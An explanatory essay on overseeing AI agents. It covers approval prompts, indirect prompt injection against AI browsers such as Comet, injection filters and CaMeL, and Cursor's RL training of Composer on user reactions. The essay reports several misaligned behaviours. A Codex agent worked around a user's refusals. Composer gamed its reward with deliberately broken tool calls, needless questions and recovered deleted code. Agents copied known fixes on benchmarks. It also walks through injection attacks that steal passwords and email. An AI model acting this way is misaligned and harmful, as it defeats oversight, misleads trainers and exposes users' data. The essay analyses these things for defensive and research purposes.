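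The harness also has to distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. Railway's 48-hour delay lets customers restore a deleted volume, but nobody can unsend an email. Some people instead decide which actions to review based on whom the work affects. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, uses auto mode for his own code but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams.

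Yan's experiment gives less reason to expect people to be stricter when they see fewer prompts. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven, and blocked 54% of the seven. With only 18 actions, though, neither group had much time to get tired.

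A third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about such an action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. It is unclear why they were more lenient than the other groups. Yan also added some people to this group after the random assignment had ended.

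The results depend on what counts as going too far. Yan included any action the task did not require, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Most people approved that call, and some may have been glad of the help. It is harder to explain why roughly four in ten people in the first two groups let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

### Control or blame

The best argument for keeping approval is that the user knows things nobody has written down. Yue knew which emails she needed, which a classifier could only have guessed. An enforced approval prompt works even if the agent forgets its instructions, and it offers the last chance to prevent a mistake before an irreversible action. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly for such reasons.

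The opposing argument is that a prompt people approve without reading does little more than record that someone agreed. In Yan's third group, people had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control. If something had gone wrong, the user would have looked responsible in the log, although the agent proposed the action and the company designed the prompt.

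Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They say companies leave oversight almost entirely to users without giving them the means to do it well. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They conclude that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them.

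This conclusion goes further than the evidence on agents. Some of the research behind it is about other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and the testers' decline within a session could be fatigue, not a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent acts while the user is still trying to understand its plan.

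Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include breaks, rotating reviewers, and having someone who does not benefit from an approval make the decision. A startup with five employees would struggle to do all of this. It could more easily adopt their suggestion of planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its testers. For example, it could occasionally insert a harmless fake request and redesign any prompt that people approve anyway. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is also a form of workplace surveillance.

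Asking for approval also works only if a refusal stops the agent from reaching the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had rejected several requests from Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on with the work, and he felt that it had found a way around what he had refused. A harness can easily block one command, but to block every other route to the same result, it would have to identify what the user objected to. Auto mode includes an instruction not to work around a block, but the agent may not follow it.

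I think the evidence supports asking a person to approve a few consequential actions, if that person sees enough to judge them. It gives little support for asking about every action.

### Work that people cannot fully check

Alignment researchers study a more general problem, called scalable oversight, of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The reviewer may have too much to check, as with 200 prompts a day, or may lack the expertise, like the developer who shipped a feature in Go. He could have asked a colleague who knew the language, but nobody would have the expertise to check the work of a system more capable than any human expert.

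Other models can help with the checking, as they do in auto mode. Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, which is a sensible precaution that a startup could copy. But Anthropic notes that this classifier would miss a bad intention if the agent's actions looked harmless and only its reasoning revealed the intention. A separate monitor would have to read the reasoning to catch such cases.

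Approvals can also mislead the people who train models. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, models could learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that tired reviewers accept. This would be a form of reward hacking that exploits reviewers' inattention. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened.

It is also hard to measure how well a model does the checking. Anthropic took its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore left out harmful actions that nobody noticed, so the classifier's true miss rate may be higher than 17%.

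## Agents that read untrusted text, and the filters sold to protect them

An agent that browses the web may face many attackers, since anyone can publish a page, whereas the agents that deleted databases or emails faced none. In July 2025 the AI search company Perplexity launched Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can read pages, open tabs and act on sites where the user has logged in. That month, researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, found that a Reddit comment could redirect the assistant.

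### The attacks on Comet

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes Brave's demonstration of an attack on Comet. A user asks Comet to summarise a Reddit page where one comment contains instructions for the assistant. Comet follows them, reads a one-time password in the user's email and posts it where the attacker can see it. The attacker can then take over the user's Perplexity account. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instructions come from the page rather than from the user.

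Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity issued a fix two days later, but it was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw seemed to be fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, then added that Perplexity still had not fully fixed it.

Brave was building a competing agent, so it had an interest in the comparison, but an audit that Perplexity itself commissioned before the launch had produced similar evidence. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how, in April 2025, the auditors used four techniques to make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an outsider, again when the user asked for a summary. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's later findings suggest that Perplexity had fixed those specific gaps but was still vulnerable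 to the same kind of attack.

More reports followed in October. Perplexity raised its severity rating for a flaw after reviewing it again, according to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025). Brave then disclosed that Comet could pick up instructions hidden in images and invisible to people, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Willison wrote that such attacks were so easy to demonstrate that he remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole".

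Perplexity responded with several layers of protection. Comet asks users to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, and warns them when it detects something suspicious, according to Evoke Security (2025). In late 2025 Perplexity added BrowseSafe, a filter that detected 91% of attacks in tests, The Decoder reports.

### AI browsers in 2026

Other AI browsers had similar weaknesses. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got all six tools it tested to leak data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne reported it in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026). A University of Washington study found serious risks in four of seven products: Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Google's Chrome with Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Perplexity and OpenAI objected that the researchers had not demonstrated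 a complete attack, according to Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026).

In August, Zenity presented more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In the worst case, a malicious calendar invitation gave an attacker full control of a PC through Perplexity's Comet in about five seconds. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. Only Google fixed everything Zenity reported, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. The other companies said they could not reproduce some flaws, already knew about them or did not think them worth fixing.

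Accounts of the presentation differ on which product held up best. SC Media names Chrome with Gemini, while Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* names Atlas. OpenAI is retiring Atlas, but Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available the same month, according to a reference in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026). In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that browser extensions could also manipulate these agents.

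LayerX and Zenity both sell security products, and their demonstrations show that attacks are possible without showing how often they harm real users.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model receives its instructions and any web page it reads in the same prompt, with no separation between them. An ordinary program, by contrast, can send a database its command and a customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as a name even if it looks like a command.

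Comet made this worse by passing page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Developers train models to give outside text less authority, but an attacker can imitate the labels that mark trusted text. The model's judgement can also be erratic. In one of Trail of Bits' attacks, a trivial change in wording determined whether the agent recognised the deception.

An agent cannot ignore every instruction on a page, because many are legitimate. A refund agent may have to follow a manufacturer's directions about which form to fill in to return a kettle. It has to decide whether each direction serves the shop's request, and an attacker will try to make a harmful direction look as if it does.

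Browsers' same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's data. An agent bypasses it by reading one site and then acting on another with the user's login, which the second site accepts as valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised.

Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Comet had all three because it could read the user's email, read a stranger's comment and post a reply. Removing any one would have prevented the theft. The homeware shop's refund agent also has all three if it can see order records, open customers' receipts and send emails. Under least privilege it would see only one customer's orders, so a malicious receipt could expose very little.

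### How a filter works

The security organisation OWASP has identified prompt injection as the most significant risk for agents that use tools, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). Many companies offer filters, a kind of guardrail that screens text, to protect against it. Microsoft sells one called Prompt Shields, while Meta's LlamaFirewall and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails are open source. Security startups sell them too, including Straiker, which argues that companies should treat all outside content as untrusted until a detection layer has evaluated it.

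Vendors seldom explain in detail how their filters perform in use. Uber, which built one for its own customer-facing agents, has done so. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads the agent's code and product requirements and drafts a list of the kinds of request the agent should accept.
2. When a user writes, a second model compares the message with the list and answers "allow" or "block" before the agent sees it.
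3. The second model checks the agent's reply in the same way before the user sees it.

A similar filter at the homeware shop would allow a question about a cracked kettle and block a request for another customer's address.

The user has to wait for both checks, so Uber wanted at least 90% of them to finish within 100 milliseconds. This ruled out models available only through OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers. A very small model was fast enough but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose a mid-sized open-weight model and ran it on its own hardware. In load tests, 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, not counting network delays. The model is fast partly because it produces only one token and can reuse earlier computation for the roughly 93% of its input that is the same each time.

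Uber reports that in production the filter blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. On the researchers' own benchmark, the rates were 3.6% and 4.7%. The system also rejects 2.1% of prompts because they are too long, without examining them. If the 1% figure leaves these out, Uber may be turning away more legitimate requests than it reports.

Pal and colleagues found that describing an agent's job works better than listing attacks. A filter with only a list of forbidden requests caught 87% of attacks but 14.5% of harmless requests that fell outside the agent's job. Adding the forbidden list to a list of permitted requests raised false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%.

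They also found that a filter needs constant maintenance, because agents gain new features and users change what they ask for. Uber first runs each new version in "shadow mode", which records its decisions without enforcing them. It also tests the version on examples that were not used to develop it, and a person has to approve it before it goes live. The rules are separate from the software that runs the model, so a team can change them or restore an old version quickly. A startup could copy most of this, but someone would have to review the mistakes for every business customer.

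Uber's tests cover only hostile or off-topic users. The filter does not inspect web pages, documents or the agent's tool calls, so it would not have examined the Reddit comment that redirected Comet.

### Why most blocked messages are harmless

Even a filter with low error rates can block far more legitimate messages than attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million messages are hostile, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows 2% of hostile ones. It would block 9,990 legitimate messages and 980 hostile ones.

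| | Hostile | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 980 | 9,990 | 10,970 |
| Allowed | 20 | 989,010 | 989,030 |

Only about 9% of the blocked messages are hostile, so the filter blocks roughly ten legitimate messages for every attack it stops. The false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the blocked messages to be hostile. The company could ask a person to review all 10,970 blocked messages, but reviewer fatigue would be a problem here too.

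Perplexity's data show a similar pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Perplexity and two universities, reports that a classifier in a deployed browser agent flagged about 603,000 pages between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers combined these with other suspicious pages, removed duplicates, and had three models vote on the remaining 1.09 million. The vote identified 58,036 pages with a real injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct by that measure.

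False alarms also add up when an agent reads many pages. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless HTML pages, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14%. If an agent reads 20 such pages for one task and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 24% with the small detector and about 95% with the larger model.

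There is still a good reason to use a separate filter. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

### Attackers who adapt

In the example above, 20 attacks get through, but this holds only if future attacks resemble past ones. A false-allow rate of 2% is an average over the attacks in a particular test. Real attackers can change their approach after a failure, then reuse whatever works. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learned from each failure would probably need fewer attempts to have the same chance.

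In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Later tests of browser agents gave similar results. Chen and colleagues found that injections copied from real websites worked on only a few percent of tasks. After software revised the injections in response to each agent's behaviour, their average success rate reached 79%, and the highest was 95%.

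*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacking model that was given a description of each defence and up to ten tries per page. Against one detector, attacks on a browser agent succeeded 16% of the time before they were adapted to the defence and 81% afterwards. The researchers then retrained a different detector on their attack pages, which reduced successful attacks to zero but raised false alarms on harmless pop-ups from about 1% to 39% for one kind of agent and 77% for another. The retrained detector had mostly learned to flag pop-ups in general. The agents ran on small models, so commercial products might resist these attacks better.

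In a test of this kind, Uber's filter still blocked over 85% of attacks when the attacking model had the exact list of permitted requests. But the attacking models were commercial models that often refused to write attacks, so a determined person might get more attacks through.

Filters still have some use despite these results. Many attackers copy old attacks, and a filter that stops those forces other attackers to work harder. But a startup shouldn't treat a vendor's detection rate as the chance that an agent with access to customers' email will be safe.

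### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Another approach assumes that some attacks will succeed and limits the damage. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until companies can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

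A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three. A travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's details, for example, should ask before booking. A research agent can browse freely if it has no access to the user's accounts. Under this rule, Comet could have summarised the Reddit page in a session with no access to email.

The refund agent needs all three to do its job. The shop could require approval for every payment, or build a payment tool that can only refund the purchase price to the original card. An injected instruction to pay a different card would then fail.

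Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that has private data and can make changes complies with the rule if it reads nothing untrusted, but it could still delete a production database without an attacker, as PocketOS's agent did. Meta also says that users may confirm a warning without thinking. Meta does not estimate how many tasks the rule would prevent agents from completing.

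CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, goes further by separating the model that plans from the model that reads. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison. Suppose the homeware shop asks its agent to find the manufacturer's latest email about the kettle and tell the accountant how much credit it offers.

1. A planning model sees the shop's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the amount and send it to the accountant.
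2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads it and returns the amount.
3. The software keeps track of which values came from untrusted sources. Before each tool call, it checks the company's rules, such as one that customer records may go only to staff.

If the email contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the second model may treat it as genuine but cannot carry it out, and the program has no step that sends the list. The manufacturer can still lie about the credit, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions and cannot verify the information the agent reads.

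### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on a standard benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. But when Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models on multi-step professional tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

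Most of the failures occurred because the agent could not change its plan after seeing new information. For example, if the manufacturer's email said the offer was in an attachment, a program with no step for opening attachments would fail.

In a separate test with fixed attacks, CaMeL lowered the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The few that succeeded exploited systems with several agents. One agent read malicious text and passed it to another, which treated it as a trusted instruction, even though CaMeL protected each agent individually. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by keeping instructions and untrusted data separate when agents communicate. This separation lowered the task completion rate by about another three points.

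The loss in performance is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the planner has to choose actions without seeing where anything is. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible situations in advance. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and an attacker could still use a fake button to send it down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

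There is little evidence that companies have adopted CaMeL commercially. Ilia Shumailov, one of its creators, and several other researchers on these studies work at AI Sequrity Company, but that does not show that anyone has bought such a system. Filters are more common, and Uber and Meta both use them in production. They are also easier to add, because a company can put a filter in front of an existing agent but would have to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL.

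Some startups might lose less from CaMeL than the benchmarks suggest. In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, developers had already fixed the order of the agent's tasks. CaMeL stops an agent from changing its plan, so an agent whose plan is already fixed loses little. A product like Comet would lose much more, because people use it for its ability to respond to whatever it finds.

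### Whether the problem can be solved

Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". According to Gulf News, OpenAI told Zenity that it was an area of active research. *Agents Rule of Two*, a November 2025 post on the security blog mbgsec, welcomed Meta's statement but complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said the problem could be fixed.

Some evidence suggests that newer models resist prompt injection better. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, fixed attacks without CaMeL in place succeeded 36% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, in 949 attempts on each. But the researchers caution that tailored attacks might still work against GPT-5.5, and they cite a large competition that found successful attacks against every leading model it tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed only 2.1% of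 the injections, but it also completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

The acceptable attack success rate depends on what the agent can do. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking or company systems. Straiker quotes Microsoft's guidance to "reduce the agent's ability to cause harm even when successfully manipulated". In its guide for businesses, OpenAI likewise recommends checking whom an agent is acting for and keeping its tasks within set limits.

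Meta concedes that its rule will not easily fit some of the products people most want, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Meta is researching whether other agents could supervise them. But the same untrusted text could also mislead a supervising agent that reads it.

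## Cursor's coding model and training on users' reactions

Filters, permissions and approval prompts leave the model unchanged. Cursor, the company whose support bot invented a policy, also offers a coding agent that runs on its own model, Composer, so it can correct bad behaviour by changing the model's weights. Most of the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues did not attempt this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updated the weights several times a day using its customers' reactions. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

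Cursor was a startup at the time. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November.

Cursor's coding models Composer 2 and 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor left this out when it announced Composer 2, and its co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor trained Kimi further on code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Training on real users' reactions comes after these steps.

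### A new version every five hours

A simulated session can copy a programmer's computer quite closely, but it is much harder to copy the programmer. Cursor therefore also trains on real sessions:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer, called a checkpoint, to its users.
2. Its software records how they respond, over billions of tokens of interactions.
3. Cursor turns those responses into rewards.
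4. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and applies the changes.
5. It tests the new version for signs that it has become worse. One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
6. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed helps because Cursor should train each version on users' reactions to that same version. Reactions to an older version are a poorer guide to what the current one should change, and training on them makes it easier to strengthen a habit beyond the point where it helps.

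Real users also provide less information per task than a simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies Cursor with computing infrastructure, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that in simulation a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which shows how often it succeeds. A real user gives it one attempt, and a strange result wastes her time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that a model has to be good before training on users' reactions can improve it, because nobody gives feedback on a model they don't want to use.

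Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or starting rates and doesn't specify whether the changes are relative. If 10% of users originally sent a dissatisfied follow-up, the new rate would be 9.7% if the fall was relative, or 6.9% if it was in percentage points.

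Cassano would not discuss the reward signal, but the first two measures probably also resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards. If so, they are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that the code improved.

### Broken tool calls

A model can game its reward, for example by splitting its code into needlessly small functions to score better for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of such reward hacking that affected Composer's training on real users.

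Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. At first, Cursor discarded examples with these calls from the training data. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Simple numbers show why this paid. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt is worth, on average:

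p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

An attempt with an 80% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.6, and one with a 20% chance has −0.6. An example with a broken call is discarded, so its reward is zero. A broken call therefore has a higher expected reward than an attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor's real rewards are more complicated, but the incentive is the same.

A habit can spread even if training never rewards it. Suppose Composer is given a hard task 100 times and makes five broken calls and 95 honest attempts, each attempt with a 20% chance of success. If 19 attempts succeed and 76 fail, training mostly makes honest attempts less likely. It doesn't act directly on the broken calls. But the probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to one, so broken calls become more likely as honest attempts become less likely. In the next 100 tries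 there may be eight broken calls, and later more.

On an easy task with an 80% chance of success, the same process makes honest attempts more likely and broken calls rarer. The model therefore ends up breaking its calls mainly on hard tasks, which looks calculated. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but the process requires no plan, only that the model's internal processing distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones.

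The threshold can also be higher than one half. Many training methods subtract an average reward, so only better-than-average results count as good. If Composer succeeded on 70% of all tasks, its average reward would be 0.4, and training would discourage honest attempts on any task with less than a 70% chance of success.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. A broken call then gets a reward of −1, so a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

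Discarding other kinds of example could create a similar loophole. Some researchers leave out simulated runs that exceed a maximum length, so a model could avoid a penalty by rambling until it reached the limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor kept these runs because small tests showed no benefit from discarding them. It also cites a study in which discarding them made outputs grow too quickly.

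Cursor had earlier used the same arithmetic deliberately in training Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so training favours showing nothing when p is below 25%.

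The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, so the model had mostly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected. Staying silent was a useful option for Tab because unwanted suggestions distract people, whereas Cursor had unintentionally given Composer a way to avoid penalties.

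### Questions in place of edits

In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply.

When a request is vague, such as "clean up the login page", it is often better to ask what the user means than to guess. Cursor wants Composer to do this, but Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. In the simple example, a question is worth zero and an edit is worth 2p − 1, so asking scores higher whenever p is below one half, even if the request is clear but difficult. If the user's answer doesn't raise p above one half, asking again is still the safest choice.

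Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate. It has not published the new formula. One possible repair would be to charge for each question. Suppose a question costs 0.2:

| Request | Edit at once | Ask, then edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: the answer raises p from 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clear: the answer raises p from 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

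The model would now ask about the ambiguous request and carry out the clear one. But on a clear request with p at 0.3, an edit has an expected reward of −0.4, while a question that ends the conversation gets −0.2, so the model would still score better by asking a needless question. A larger penalty for questions closes that loophole but encourages the model to guess when it should ask.

A steady editing rate also cannot show whether Composer asks questions at the right times. Cursor tests this separately by checking how the model handles ambiguous prompts and whether it leaves the code alone when a user only wants an answer.

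### What users notice within an hour

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on real users gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users object when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Cassano offers some support for this, saying that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks they have learned will earn more reward there. Sessions with real users contain no simulated environment for models to recognise.

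Cursor's two cases only partly support the argument. Broken calls presumably annoyed users, but the model could not learn from that annoyance while Cursor was discarding those examples. In the other case, Cursor credits its monitoring with finding the problem. Jackson and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a higher reward means a better model by definition if the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking happens when it doesn't.

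Another limit is that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but many faults take longer to appear. The table shows how a user would probably react to five faults within that hour.

| Fault | Likely reaction within an hour | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not run | She complains or removes the edit | Discourages the fault |
| The agent asks needless questions | She repeats herself or gives up | Discourages it, if the reward counts this |
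| Working code contains a security hole | She keeps the edit | Encourages it |
| The agent weakens a test so that it passes | She keeps the edit unless she reads the test | Often encourages it |
| The agent praises a poor design | She is pleased and carries on | Encourages it |

Suppose Composer can write code quickly or carefully, and users keep 88% of the quick edits and 85% of the careful ones. Suppose also that 5% of the quick edits cause a fault within six months, compared with 1% of the careful ones. A reward based on users' reactions in the first hour would favour the quick edits, and collecting more of those reactions would only make it do so more reliably.

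Waiting longer would reveal many hidden defects, but it may not reveal flattery, since a user may never learn that the praise was undeserved. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the sycophancy of recent OpenAI chat models as evidence that reward hacking persists despite attempts to prevent it. The problem is probably somewhat smaller in coding, because a user who has been flattered can still see that a broken program doesn't run.

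Users' reactions are a better guide for Composer than they would be for many other products, because a programmer and her employer usually both want the code to work. The homeware shop's customers, by contrast, are happiest when they get their money back, whether they ask on day 12 or day 34. A refund agent trained on their reactions would drift towards the lenient behaviour in Amla's story, but this time the change would be in the model's weights. The startup would have to include the shop's judgement in the reward, for instance by penalising every refund that broke the policy.

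Cursor expects feedback to come later as agents take on longer tasks. It has already weighted the training of a newer model, Grok 4.7, towards problems that take many hours. Jackson and colleagues think later feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. It should also reveal more faults. However, a single judgement on several hours of work makes it hard to tell which step caused a problem.

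Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a partial solution. If one of the model's hundreds of tool calls is to a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point in the record and calculates what the model would probably have done after seeing it. Cursor then trains the model to behave that way without the reminder. This can correct a specific mistake, but only of a kind that Cursor already knows how to recognise.

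### The benchmark audit

Tests before each deployment could catch some of what users miss, if they measure the right thing. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain looked at how often tests fail to do so. In SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark, agents try to fix real bugs from software projects. The maintainers have already fixed these bugs, so an agent can sometimes find the answer online or in the project's saved history.

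Cursor gave a model the records of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, but did not tell it which had passed. The model judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful solutions. Across all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%. In one case from a related benchmark, the agent could not reproduce a bug because the installed program already contained the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

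Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for downloading approved software packages.

| Benchmark and model | Standard conditions | Stricter conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro: Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
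| SWE-bench Multilingual: GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models cheat far more. That is true of the Claude models here, but he notes that OpenAI's models did not show the same increase.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's 87.1% score came from retrieved fixes, retrieval accounted for about 55 percentage points, but the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked the main routes to those fixes. The model could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. The 14-point drop may also overstate the effect of cheating, because the restrictions kept the agent from reading ordinary documentation too.

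The audit also cannot show how often agents copy existing fixes in ordinary work, where the fix for a company's private bug is not online. When a fix does exist, most programmers would want the agent to find it. Jain accepts that broad access is part of the task in some tests, and objects only when it changes what the score means. He also found that telling the model to keep working without stopping increased the attempts to find fixes. Cursor's copies of the tasks were made before a change that removed later fixes from the history. The auditor was also a model, so the 63% figure depends on how well it told copying apart from legitimate research.

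The audit also does not show that training on users' reactions made Composer more likely to look up answers. Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, but Jain did not compare versions of Composer with and without that training. Cursor deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering result about its own model, but it also had an interest in the conclusion, because Jain recommends private benchmarks such as CursorBench. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* later admitted that an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered that model's training data, giving it an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

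### Workarounds in simulated training

Composer 2.5 also found shortcuts in the simulated tasks Cursor created to train it. In some of these tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working program, Composer has to write it again, and software tests check the result. Cursor reports that in one task, Composer found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code and worked out its format to recover a deleted part of the program. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface.

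A programmer who had lost her source files might welcome either solution. Both count as reward hacking because Cursor wanted the model to practise writing the feature, and the model could pass the tests without writing it. Cursor found both cases with agents that monitor training.

The earlier Composer 2 had also learned to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and, at times, to use only the terminal. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits when it saw them. The model can learn to exploit each new reward too, so Cursor has to keep monitoring.

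### Other companies that train their own models

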